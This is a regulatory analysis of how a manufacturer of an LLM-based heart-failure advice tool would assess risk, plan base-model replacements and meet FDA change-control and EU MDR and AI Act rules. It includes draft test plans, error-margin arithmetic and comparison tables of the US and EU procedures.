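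The method is therefore useful for flagging possible problems but is poor evidence of safety. A large movement is a reason to run more behavioural tests, and only a comparison with a version trained on harmless data can suggest that the movement is harmful. The manufacturer would also need many examples of the behaviour that concerns it, such as deference about weight, to build a reading for it. None of this is possible with a hosted model, though Kaplan found that testing with reasoning turned off recovers much of the same information.

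### Recording the hazard under ISO 14971

Device manufacturers generally manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971, and FDA discusses how the standard relates to its own weighing of benefits and risks in an appendix to its benefit-risk guidance. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, describe how the process works under the MDR. The manufacturer identifies hazards (potential sources of harm) and the situations in which they could hurt someone. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, adds controls, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable under its own policy.

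An entry for the nurse's sister might look like this, with invented figures for the harm and the scales:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The base model defers to a patient who cites a health professional |
| Hazardous situation | The tool tells a patient with a real two-kilo gain to carry on as usual |
| Harm | Fluid builds up, and the patient needs hospital care or dies |
| Probability before controls | 50 wrong answers in 100,000 conversations; if one in ten leads to an admission, 5 admissions |
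| Control | The override rule, which reads the connected scales |
| Remaining risk | If the scales are offline in one conversation in ten, 5 wrong answers and an admission about every two years |
| Evidence | Directed tests with the scales online and offline |

The hard part is estimating how likely a hazard is. According to Onitiu and colleagues, when manufacturers cannot do this for a novel hazard, they rate it by severity alone. They argue that this leads to one of two mistakes with a language model. The manufacturer may assume the worst outcome for every invented fact, which makes the whole device look unacceptable. Or it may give such errors a low severity because they are a normal feature of the technology, and so accept a danger it has not measured.

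Splitting the probability into p and q avoids part of this problem, because the manufacturer can estimate p from directed tests and q from a count of past patient messages. For unknown triggers it has neither estimate, but it can still record the general hazard that the model advises a patient with a real gain to carry on for an unforeseen reason. Controls that work whatever the reason, such as the override rule, are most useful here.

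#### The argument for working backward

Onitiu and colleagues also think that the usual direction of hazard analysis fits language models poorly. Under the MDR, the manufacturer starts from the intended purpose, derives the hazards from it, controls them and then monitors the device. Their example is a tool that helps family doctors decide whom to refer for suspected lung cancer. One doctor asks it to look for signs of cancer on an X-ray, but another asks it to rule out a lung abscess. If the tool answers the second request, it is being used for a purpose whose hazards nobody analysed.

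Controls can also fall short in ways that the original analysis would not predict. For example, human reviewers can train a model to avoid obviously false statements about pneumonia. The model may still invent a pneumonia symptom for a patient who does not have the disease, in a sentence that would be correct for a patient who does.

The researchers propose that manufacturers examine how the model behaves with different users and questions, which errors remain, and what trade-offs each correction involves before deciding on the intended use. This would supplement the MDR's process without replacing it.

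The argument for exploratory testing of the base model is persuasive for inherited dispositions. An analyst who starts from the intended use, "tells patients when to seek care", will list wrong advice as a hazard but has no particular reason to consider that the tool might claim to have a sister who is a nurse. A tester who spends a week arguing with the base model might well encounter that claim.

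The argument is weaker for narrow tools. The existing process already requires the manufacturer to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a question about an abscess, and a tool that can return only items from a fixed list will not turn into a general adviser on lung disease. Open-ended exploration also has no obvious stopping point, and a manufacturer would have to repeat much of it for every new base model. Onitiu and colleagues acknowledge that the approach needs better documentation from the companies that supply the base models.

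### Which test suits which trait

The table rates how likely each directed test is to reveal a trait that the manufacturer already suspects, except in the last row.

| Trait | Paired cases | Pressing a wrong belief | Long conversations | Other base models | Developer's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Sensitivity to social description | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor if all models share it | Poor |
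| Guessing | Good, if a source is removed | Fair | Fair | Good | Good, if the developer measures it |
| Drift beyond the intended use | Poor | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Falling back on pretraining in unfamiliar tasks | Poor | Poor | Fair, if the test includes those tasks | Fair | Fair |
| Planted false facts | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good, if the other model is clean | Poor |
| Changes from the manufacturer's own training | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good, against a matched version | None |
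| Any trait with an unknown trigger | By luck | By luck | By luck | Fair, if the models differ | Fair, as a source of ideas |

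## Planning model changes in advance under FDA rules

Test results apply to one version of the base model. When the developer announces that version 4.2 will replace 4.1, the manufacturer of the heart-failure device has to run its tests again, and it may need FDA's permission before any patient uses the new version. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer ask for that permission in advance, usually when it first submits the device.

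### When a change needs a new submission

A manufacturer with a 510(k) needs a new one before it makes a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to the intended use. The same rule generally applies after a De Novo request. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that the rule is broader for devices with premarket approval, where any change affecting safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement to the approval. The manufacturer makes the first judgement about whether a change needs a submission, and if it decides that none is needed, it records the change in its quality system.

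Enlarging the "call the clinic" button would probably not require a submission. Replacing the base model in the open-text tool almost certainly would, since the new model could change every sentence the patient reads. The answer is less clear for the version in which rules make the decision, but a model that more often misses "a bit puffed" could still lead a patient who should call the clinic to stay home.

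### From the 2019 proposal to the current guidance

FDA proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in April 2019, in a discussion paper about devices that use machine learning. Manufacturers can improve these devices by retraining them on new data, but a new submission for each round of retraining would slow this down. Covington dates the first plans to as early as 2020, before any statute mentioned them.

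The legal basis for planning changes in advance is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. Under this section, a manufacturer does not need a new 510(k) or supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan FDA has cleared or approved. FDA may set performance requirements for the changes, require particular labelling, and require notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

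FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version on 4 December 2024. It reissued the guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Its web page for the reissue describes the same three-part plan but lists no differences from the December 2024 text.

Section 515C covers 510(k)s and premarket approvals. FDA also accepts plans in De Novo requests, and expects that the special controls it writes for those devices may include requirements for the plan. Special controls apply to every later device of the same type, so if FDA adopted the heart-failure tool manufacturer's test for patients who explain away a weight gain, competitors might have to run a similar test.

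### What goes into a plan

A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the device should have afterwards. It also states how often the changes will happen, whether a person or software will make them, and whether every device will get the same ones.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will manage its data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes pass marks that the manufacturer sets in advance.
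- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination, and explains how the tests will keep the device safe and effective.

FDA wants the manufacturer to compare each modified version with the original device as well as with the previous version, so that small declines in performance don't add up over successive updates. Suppose a plan allowed each version to give wrong advice up to five percentage points more often than the one before. Three updates could then raise the rate from 6% to 21%. If the limit were instead five points above the original device's rate, no version could exceed 11%.

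If a change misses its pass mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the device unchanged. It may test again only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a server crash during the test.

If a manufacturer departs from its authorised plan, FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell and allows the agency to seek its seizure. Even a small departure can require a new submission. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a company needs one because it retrains its ventilator software for a group of patients, as planned, but has to establish the right answers by a different method from the one in its protocol. The heart-failure manufacturer could face the same problem if new clinical guidelines set the weight gain that should prompt a call at one and a half kilos instead of two. A manufacturer may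 always skip a planned change, or file a new submission for it instead of relying on the plan.

### Limits, labelling and predicates

FDA describes three kinds of change that may suit a plan. The manufacturer can improve measured performance by retraining on new data, extend the device to new sources of input or compatible hardware, or make certain changes in use, such as adapting the device to a subgroup of its existing patients. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. FDA also generally expects the indications for use (the condition and patients the device is for) to stay the same.

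In another example, a company whose software analyses skin lesions for doctors can use its plan to extend the software to any smartphone with a camera that meets a minimum specification. It cannot use the plan to offer the software to patients, because that would create risks it has not assessed. FDA also recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. If FDA and the manufacturer cannot agree on a plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and FDA may still authorise the device.

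The manufacturer should state in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After each change, the manufacturer should describe what it changed and how the device now performs, but not changes it has yet to make. For a patient at home, "The app may ask you to call the clinic more often than before" would be more useful than "now runs on version 4.2".

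Under section 515C, an applicant that uses a changed device as the predicate for a new 510(k) must also compare its product with the version that FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. If the heart-failure tool moved from 4.1 to 4.3 under its plan, a competitor would still have to compare its product with the tool on 4.1. This stops changes that FDA has not individually reviewed from becoming the standard for other products. But if the developer has retired 4.1 by then, the competitor cannot run the old version and has to rely on published results. Once FDA clears a new 510(k) for the updated tool, that version can also serve as a predicate.

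### Automatic and continuous updates

A plan may cover changes that software makes automatically, including continuous learning. FDA promises only to consider such plans. It suggests that manufacturers limit what automatic updates can change and discuss these plans with the agency before filing. The updates can be the same for every device or differ between hospitals or patients. For example, the heart-failure tool might learn which follow-up questions each patient answers most fully, while the plan keeps the three permitted answers and the weight rule unchanged.

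The overnight switch from 4.1 to 4.2 under a general product name would not qualify as an automatic update of this kind, because the manufacturer's protocol would require it to test the new version before the switch, and the developer would already have made it. A device that relies on such a name would therefore probably deviate from its own plan the first time the developer updated the model.

At its November 2024 meeting, two weeks before it published the guidance, FDA reported that it had not authorised any unlocked devices. It does not appear to have announced one since. The 2024 statement probably still holds for generative devices, because the government spokesperson said in September 2026 that FDA had authorised no generative devices of any kind. It is less certain whether FDA has since authorised a predictive device that updates itself.

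### How few devices have a plan

In a letter in JAMA Health Forum, Patryk Dabek of Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues examined 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 (5.4%). The first plan in the sample dates from the third quarter of 2023 (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

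The researchers looked for four elements in each plan:

| Element | Share of the 43 plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The researchers worked from FDA's databases, so the missing elements may be missing only from the public summaries. FDA would be unlikely to authorise a plan that listed no changes, for example. Of the plans that covered notification, 70% used labelling or instructions for use, 33% used messages in the interface, 30% used direct correspondence and 18% used release notes. Heart-failure patients would be more likely to see a message in the app than a revised set of instructions.

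Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and think manufacturers face barriers that nobody has yet identified. Uptake may also be low because many manufacturers rarely change their models, or prefer to file a submission after a change is finished. Eglovitch does not report what kinds of change the plans covered, so it is unclear whether any allowed a new base model. UpDoc's plan does not list a new base model among its changes.

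### Whether a plan can cover a model that does not yet exist

Version 4.2 is not ruled out just because it does not exist yet. FDA also authorises plans for retrained models before those models exist. In both cases, the agency authorises a procedure and a set of pass marks, and it accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. The skin-lesion example also covers future smartphones, as long as their cameras meet the specification.

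But a base model is harder to specify than a camera. Resolution and colour accuracy cover much of what matters in a picture of a mole, but no short list of properties would predict how a model responds to a patient who blames her symptoms on her dinner. A manufacturer that retrains its own model also knows what it changed. FDA expects manufacturers to justify each change to a model's architecture, and the heart-failure manufacturer could not do this for 4.2 if the developer never disclosed the architecture.

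The impact assessment is similarly difficult because the manufacturer has to discuss the risks of the change but knows only how 4.1 tends to behave. Hall Render reports that FDA acknowledges in its August 2026 discussion paper that changes to generative devices may be difficult to specify fully in advance.

A manufacturer could therefore write a plan for a future base model under the guidance, but it would have to justify the plan almost entirely through the tests. None of FDA's six hypothetical devices involves switching to a new model from an outside supplier, so the manufacturer would have no official example to follow.

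### A draft plan for the heart-failure tool

Suppose the manufacturer submits the open-text tool on version 4.1, with its override rule. Its description of modifications could read as follows:

> The manufacturer may replace the base model up to twice a year, each time with the next fully released version in the same product line from the same developer. A named employee approves each change, and all patients eventually receive it. The intended use, the three permitted answers, the filter and the override rule stay the same. The manufacturer may repeat its further training with the same conversations and reword its instructions, but only before it opens the sealed test cases.

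The plan would exclude preview versions, other developers' models, and new inputs such as voice or photographs. The protocol could then set these tests, with illustrative numbers:

| Step | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts | 1,000 past patient messages | The model records at least 98% of weights and symptoms correctly |
| 2. Advice | 400 sealed cases, ten runs each, override rule on | At least 98% of patients who need a call or hospital get that advice, and at most 5% of stable patients go to hospital |
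| 3. Pressure | 600 sealed cases in which patients explain away a real gain, rule off | Wrong advice is less than five points more common than on 4.1, allowing for chance |
| 4. Valid explanations | 200 sealed cases such as the winter boots | The tool accepts at least 90% of explanations that a second weighing confirms |
| 5. Irrelevant details | 500 pairs with and without a social detail | The detail shifts advice no more than repeating the unchanged case does |
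| 6. Missing sources | 200 questions whose answers the tester has removed from the documents | The tool invents an answer to no more than 5% |
| 7. Open search | Two nurses and a software tester try to mislead the tool for a week | They find no new kind of error that would keep a patient in need of care at home |
| 8. First patients | 500 patients for two weeks, with a nurse checking all advice the same day | The tool misses no emergency |

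#### How the margin works

Suppose 4.1 gives wrong advice in 36 of the 600 cases in step 3 (6%) and 4.2 does so in 48 (8%). The difference is two points, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is 4.9 points, so 4.2 barely passes. If 4.2 made 54 errors (9%), the upper end would be about 6 points and it would fail. FDA uses the same kind of limit, called a non-inferiority margin, in its example of a patient monitor whose maker wants to reduce false alarms without losing much sensitivity.

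A narrower margin is safer but requires more test cases. To have a 95% chance of passing, a new version that is exactly as good as 4.1 needs about 590 independent cases with a margin of five points and about 3,700 with a margin of two. The manufacturer can justify the wider margin by pointing to the override rule. If the scales are offline in one in ten of these conversations, an error rate of 11% with the rule off would mean wrong advice in about 1.1% of the total.

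Step 8 checks the release and cannot replace step 3. At the rate assumed in the validation plan, 500 patients would explain away a real gain in only about 25 conversations over two weeks.

#### Keeping the test cases fresh

FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent bias if they reuse test data. The safest approach is to use each sealed case for only one update. Steps 2 to 4 would then require 1,200 new cases per update, or 2,400 a year at the maximum pace of two updates a year.

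The manufacturer has to compare every new version with the original, 4.1, but if the model is hosted, it cannot run new cases on 4.1 after the developer retires it. It could write several batches of test cases early, run them on 4.1 and save the replies. The contractual ban on training with test cases would then matter even more, because the developer's computers would receive the cases long before the manufacturer used them on later versions. A manufacturer with downloaded weights can keep 4.1 and avoid the problem.

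#### The fallback

FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning to an earlier version. While the developer runs both versions, the manufacturer can go back to 4.1 if 4.2 misses an emergency in step 8. Once the developer shuts down 4.1, the manufacturer needs to fall back on the fixed questionnaire stored in the app. The manufacturer should include this questionnaire in its original submission, because adding it later could require FDA's review.

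The plan shortens the time that patients must use the questionnaire instead of the chat. If replacing the model takes 175 days, as estimated earlier, 60 days' notice would leave patients without the chat for 115 days. An authorised plan removes FDA's 85-day review, which cuts the replacement time to 90 days and the gap to 30. The manufacturer would still have to negotiate a longer notice period to avoid a gap altogether.

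### Where the draft becomes too vague

FDA could judge the first six steps in advance because each has a defined set of cases and a numerical pass mark. Step 7 is much harder to authorise, but it is the step most likely to reveal a disposition that 4.1 did not have.

Suppose 4.2 tends to reassure patients by citing their own history, as in "You were fine after last week's gain, so carry on as usual." The first six steps might not catch this, because the manufacturer wrote the test cases for them around the weaknesses of 4.1. A nurse might notice it in step 7, but someone would then have to decide whether it was a new kind of error or a familiar one in different words. The manufacturer can reduce this discretion by specifying the testers' qualifications and hours, and by treating any disagreement between them as a failure. But even if the testers found no new kinds of error, FDA would still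 have little evidence that 4.2 had none.

The phrase "next fully released version" is also vague, because the developer chooses the version numbers and 4.2 could be a small correction or an entirely new model. The manufacturer could add a more specific limit by running 10,000 past messages through both versions. If the advice changed in more than 3% of them, for instance, the new version would fall outside the plan and need a submission. A model could stay below that limit and still have a dangerous tendency that few of the messages trigger, but FDA would at least have a boundary that did not depend on how the developer named the version.

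The table gives estimates of how likely FDA would be to accept different versions of the plan. FDA has not published a decision on any of them.

| Planned change | Prospects | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.2, if it is already available at filing | Good | The manufacturer can submit test results |
| Next version, in the rules-decide tool | Fair to good | Fixed rules still determine the advice |
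| Next version, in the open-text tool | Uncertain | FDA would have to rely on tests that may miss new dispositions |
| A named model from another developer, tested before filing | Fair | FDA can review the results, but the models may differ in many ways |
| Any later model from any developer | Very poor | The change is too broad to assess |

The manufacturer could therefore improve its chances by waiting for 4.2 before it files, if the developer plans to release it soon. It could also test a second developer's model and ask FDA to authorise both configurations from the start, which would give it a replacement without relying on a plan for an unknown model. Either way, it should use FDA's Q-Submission programme to get feedback on a proposed plan before it submits the device. FDA does not authorise a plan at that stage, but it can say whether a change of base model is worth including.

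### Changes that the developer starts

In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA distinguishes between changes the manufacturer makes, changes from a model's continuing evolution, and updates by the developer of a third-party foundation model. Arnold & Porter reports that the agency is considering controls ranging from only requiring the manufacturer to document a change in its quality system to requiring FDA's authorisation before the change is made. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is one of the options in between.

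According to Innolitics, FDA asks in Question 22 which changes can stay within the quality system, and in Question 24 how manufacturers should detect changes to third-party models and determine whether they affect the device. Covington adds that the agency asks about contractual arrangements and technical controls. After a change, the manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks from its original submission and use the earlier results as a baseline, much as in the draft plan.

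Innolitics proposed one technical control before FDA asked the question. In October 2024, it published a request for FDA feedback on whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch a cloud supplier changing a model without notice. The firm advises device companies and would benefit from lighter premarket requirements, but the proposal is sensible for hosted models. Its main limit is that if the developer changes the model at noon, the tool may advise patients with the untested model for half a day before the test runs. Repeating the same cases every night also makes them unsuitable as sealed cases for the next update.

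Other commenters' preferences are less clear. The published accounts of the comments focus on the wider disputes over responsibility and new rules, and do not show which answer to Question 24 has the most support.

For now, the ordinary rule applies even when the manufacturer did not choose the change. If a nightly test shows that the hosted model has started accepting patients' explanations more often, the manufacturer should switch to the questionnaire while it investigates. If the change could significantly affect safety and no authorised plan covers it, the manufacturer will probably need a new submission before turning the chat back on.

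## Changing the model under EU rules

A change control plan that FDA has authorised has no legal effect in the European Union. If the heart-failure tool is on sale in both markets, its manufacturer must also agree the change from version 4.1 to 4.2 with its notified body, which applies a different test. Unless legislators change the law again, the AI Act will add another test in August 2028.

### Changing a certified device under the MDR

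The MDR has no single list of changes that need approval. A manufacturer's duties depend on the device's class, the chosen certification route and the manufacturer's contract with the notified body.

Annex IX governs the notified body's audit and document review. For Class III devices and some implants, it requires the manufacturer to tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use, and then wait for approval. The notified body decides whether to add a supplement to the existing certificate or carry out a new assessment.

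The heart-failure tool is probably in Class IIb, for which the wording is looser. The manufacturer must report plans for "substantial changes" to its quality system or to the range of devices the system covers, but Annex IX doesn't specify whether a new component in an existing device counts as one. The manufacturer's contract with its notified body usually settles the question, because Annex VII requires the two to agree how they will report and assess changes to a device's design, intended use or claims. Two companies with similar tools may therefore have different duties. Before signing, the manufacturer should ask how the notified body treats a new base model.

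| Change to the heart-failure tool | What the manufacturer would probably have to do |
|---|---|
| It enlarges the "call the clinic" button | Record the change |
| It adds the clinic's updated protocol to the retrieved documents | Test and record the change, and report it if the advice could differ |
| It replaces version 4.1 with 4.2 | Report the plan and wait for approval |
| It starts advising patients on extra water tablets | Apply for a new assessment, because the intended purpose is different |

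#### Whether a new base model counts

The MDCG does not appear to have published guidance on replacing a foundation model. The closest guidance is MDCG 2020-3, revised in 2023, which covers devices that still rely on certificates from before the MDR. Those devices lose their transitional status if the manufacturer changes their design significantly. For software, the guidance generally treats a change to the algorithm or architecture as significant, but not a security patch. A notified body can use it as a starting point for a tool certified under the MDR, although it does not formally apply to such tools.

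The MDR's rules on device identifiers support the same conclusion. Software needs a new identifier when a modification changes its performance, its safety or how it interprets data, and Annex VI gives new or modified algorithms as examples. Version 4.2 would probably need one. Anyone investigating an injury could then tell from the identifier which base model the patient had used.

A manufacturer would struggle to argue that a new base model is a minor change to the open-text tool, because the model composes every reply. The argument is stronger for the version in which rules make the decisions, because its clinical rules stay the same and the manufacturer can measure how often the new model, 4.2, records weights and symptoms correctly. A notified body might let the manufacturer report this change without prior approval, but the manufacturer should not assume it will.

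In a 2024 questionnaire, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, took the position that a device that keeps learning in use cannot be certified unless the manufacturer ensures that it stays within the validated limits. Much the same objection applies to a hosted model that its provider can replace without changing the name. Such a model does not learn from patients, but the manufacturer cannot say which model it validated.

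### The AI Act's test

The AI Act has its own term, "substantial modification", for a change that requires a new conformity assessment (Article 43(4)), which is the check that a product meets the law before it goes on sale. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after release that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

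Whether the change counts depends largely on how the word "affects" is read. Recital 128 refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. On that reading, an unplanned change of base model almost certainly qualifies. The manufacturer could argue that 4.2 passed every test, so the tool still complies and the change affected nothing. But the broader reading is safer, because if only a proven effect counted, a new inherited disposition that nobody had found would never trigger an assessment.

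#### Changes determined in advance

Article 43(4) also exempts some changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A change is not a substantial modification if the manufacturer had already determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires a detailed description of the planned changes to the system and its performance, together with the technical solutions that will keep it compliant.

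The heart-failure tool runs on a locked model, so the exemption does not literally cover it. King & Spalding describes the exemption more broadly, as applying to high-risk devices in general, while OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, a commentary on the official guidance of the same name, describes it as applying to learning systems. The difference may not matter much in practice, because under Article 3(23) a change that the manufacturer planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification, whether or not the system learns. It would be odd if the Act treated a tested replacement of a locked model more strictly than a device that retrains itself.

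It is less clear how specific the plan must be, and a base model that does not yet exist raises the same problem as in the American plan. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and King & Spalding expects that regulators will then have to assess how these apply to devices.

#### Systems that keep learning

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. If a system keeps learning, its developer must also eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop.

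Suppose the heart-failure tool learned from its own records and counted every patient who did not contact the clinic as correctly advised. If it wrongly told a patient to carry on, and the patient stayed at home for several days, the tool would record each of those days as a success and become more likely to give the next patient the same advice.

A locked tool can have a similar feedback loop if it sends the base model the past week's chats each morning. The rule on feedback loops would not cover that design, but the general duty to perform consistently would.

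### How the two tests fit together

The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), also known as AIB 2025-1, is a set of questions and answers on how device law and the AI Act interact. The MDCG wrote it with the AI Board, where EU countries coordinate their work on the AI Act. It is not binding, but notified bodies are likely to follow it.

Under the guidance, the manufacturer can use one procedure for both the MDR and the AI Act. According to OpenRegulatory, the notified body includes the AI Act's requirements in its assessment of the device. The manufacturer can also extend its existing quality system. RAPS quotes the guidance as calling the AI Act's quality requirements "complementary" to the MDR's, because they concern the AI system specifically, while the MDR's cover the whole device.

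The tests for changes remain separate, however. OpenRegulatory stresses that a substantial modification under the AI Act is not automatically the same as a significant or substantial change under the MDR. The manufacturer has to apply both tests to every change and record both answers, which may differ:

| Change | Does the notified body have to approve it under the MDR? | Is it a substantial modification under the AI Act? |
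|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 4.2, with no plan | Probably | Probably |
| 4.1 to 4.2, under a plan that the notified body assessed at the start | Possibly | Probably not |
| The tool no longer logs which model version gave each reply | Possibly not | Possibly, since the Act requires logs |
| A larger "call the clinic" button | No | No |

The second row matters most to a manufacturer that relies on another company's model. Even with an excellent change plan under the AI Act, the manufacturer could still have to wait for approval under the MDR, which does not mention such plans. It can ask the notified body to assess the plan at certification and accept later changes that follow it, but the notified body does not have to agree.

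King & Spalding also notes that, under the guidance, a tool that a health institution develops and uses only internally is not a high-risk system. A hospital that built its own heart-failure tool on the same base model could therefore replace the model without applying the AI Act's test, although the new version would pose the same risk to its patients.

### The law in December 2026

The MDR's rules on changes already apply, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for devices. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the Council of the EU adopted Parliament's text on 29 June 2026. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the adoption, describes the new timeline as fixed. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.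 The joint guidance of 2025 still gives the old date for devices, 2 August 2027.

#### Devices already on the market

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Omnibus clarified that this grace period applies if the manufacturer placed at least one unit on the market before the deadline. The manufacturer does not have to meet this condition again for each later customer.

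The Act's recitals equate a significant change of design with a substantial modification. If the heart-failure tool goes on sale in 2027 and its manufacturer replaces model version 4.1 in October 2028, that change could make all the high-risk requirements apply to the tool. It is unclear whether a plan that the notified body assessed only under the MDR would prevent this.

A manufacturer that expects the developer to retire 4.1 late in 2028 therefore has a reason to change models before August. The rule could also encourage a company that has downloaded a model's weights to keep using that model for years, even if a newer one would give patients better advice.

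#### Relief from overlapping duties

The AI Act overlaps with older product laws, which it lists in two sections of its Annex I. The full high-risk requirements apply to products under Section A, but very little of the Act applies directly to those under Section B. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moved the law on machinery to Section B and left the MDR in Section A. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* calls the result for medical devices a partial compromise.

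Device manufacturers may still be spared some AI Act duties, because the Commission can now limit individual duties where a product law already contains equivalent requirements for AI. According to Orrick, the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to clarify these rules, the day the duties start to apply to devices. A manufacturer could therefore prepare for two years to meet a requirement that the Commission removes just before it takes effect.

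Two smaller amendments could reduce the work of documenting a change of model. The Commission must ask standards bodies for unified standards for the AI Act and the relevant product law. Notified bodies must also accept simplified technical documentation from small firms and "small mid-caps", a new category of somewhat larger companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets.

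### The proposed revision of the MDR

The European Commission proposed a wider reform on 16 December 2025. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the MDR, the parallel regulation on diagnostic tests and the AI Act's Annex I.

#### Change plans

Under the EU's 2025 proposal, notified bodies would have to sort changes into three groups: those a manufacturer may make without notifying them, those it must notify but may make without approval, and those that need approval first (Baker McKenzie, *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic*, 2025). Where appropriate, the notified body and the manufacturer would also agree on a change control plan. The manufacturer could then make the changes in the plan without fresh approval, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. RAPS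 reports that the Commission intends these plans to cover software, including AI.

This would remove the main obstacle in the second row of the table above. But Baker McKenzie warns that relief may be slow even after the reform becomes law, because notified bodies would first have to update their procedures and contracts. A notified body could also rely on the words "where appropriate" to refuse a plan for a base model that does not yet exist.

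EU plans might have an advantage over American ones because notified bodies already audit manufacturers at least once a year. An auditor could check soon after the change how the manufacturer had tested 4.2 and whether its testers had disagreed about a result. FDA can also inspect manufacturers, but it does not routinely review each change made under a plan.

#### Moving devices to Section B

The proposal would also move the MDR to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act that made specific requirements applicable, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*.

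Industry supports putting AI requirements into device law. The trade association MedTech Europe argued in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, published during the Omnibus negotiations, that Parliament's position at that stage would not delete or weaken the high-risk requirements for devices. It also pointed out that the standards and implementing measures manufacturers needed were not yet in place.

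The case for the move is fairly strong for model changes. A manufacturer would apply one test instead of two to 4.2, and the MDR already requires risk management, technical documentation and clinical evidence. But the saving may be smaller than it sounds, because the joint guidance already allows a single assessment by one notified body.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, opposes the move. In its September statement, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it warned against removing medical devices from the AI Act while attention was on the MDR reform. Some of its members have sister companies that work as notified bodies and could lose business if independent assessment shrank, just as MedTech Europe's members would save money. But its concern is reasonable, because the AI Act has detailed requirements on training data, logs and human oversight, which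 device law covers only in general terms. If the Commission delayed the further act, devices would have no equivalent rules in the meantime.

A manufacturer that depends on another company's model could also no longer insist on the technical access it needs to comply. Article 25, which will require a written agreement between the manufacturer and its component suppliers, does not apply to products under Section B. The model developer would still owe the manufacturer general documentation.

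It would be better to add change plans and a supplier duty to the MDR before moving devices out of Section A. The Omnibus also gives the Commission the less drastic option of removing duplicate duties one at a time while leaving the others in force.

#### How far the proposal has gone

The proposal is not yet law. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that Parliament's health committee has adopted its position. The committee voted on 3 December 2026, and the TÜV-Verband warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The warning suggests that the committee did not remove the exemption for devices entirely.

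The full Parliament is due to vote on the reform in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). The Council must also approve it, because the two institutions legislate on an equal footing (European Parliament, *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices*, 2025). If they agree on the move before August 2028, the AI Act's test for modifications might never apply to devices. Until then, manufacturers have to prepare for both outcomes.

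### Changing the heart-failure tool's base model

The table compares the steps for moving the open-text tool from 4.1 to 4.2. The last column assumes that the proposed reform has not become law.

| Step | United States | EU in December 2026 | EU from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the legal test | Could the change significantly affect safety or effectiveness? | Is it a substantial change under Annex IX or the contract? | The same, plus the AI Act's test |
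| Use an advance plan | Possible, if FDA authorised one that covers 4.2 | Only if the notified body agrees to honour one | A plan can satisfy the AI Act, but the MDR's test remains |
| Test 4.2 | Follow the plan, or gather evidence for a new submission | Update the risk file and clinical evaluation | The same, plus checks on logs, oversight and other AI Act duties |
| Get permission | None under a plan; otherwise FDA must clear the change | The notified body probably has to approve it | The notified body covers both laws in one assessment |
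| Release 4.2 | Update the labelling | Update the technical documentation, instructions and probably the identifier | The same, with the AI Act's documentation |

As calculated earlier, with 60 days' notice and an American plan that covers 4.2, American patients would get the new version on day 90, after 30 days on the fixed questionnaire. If the notified body needed another 90 days for its review, European patients would get 4.2 on day 180, after 120 days on the questionnaire.

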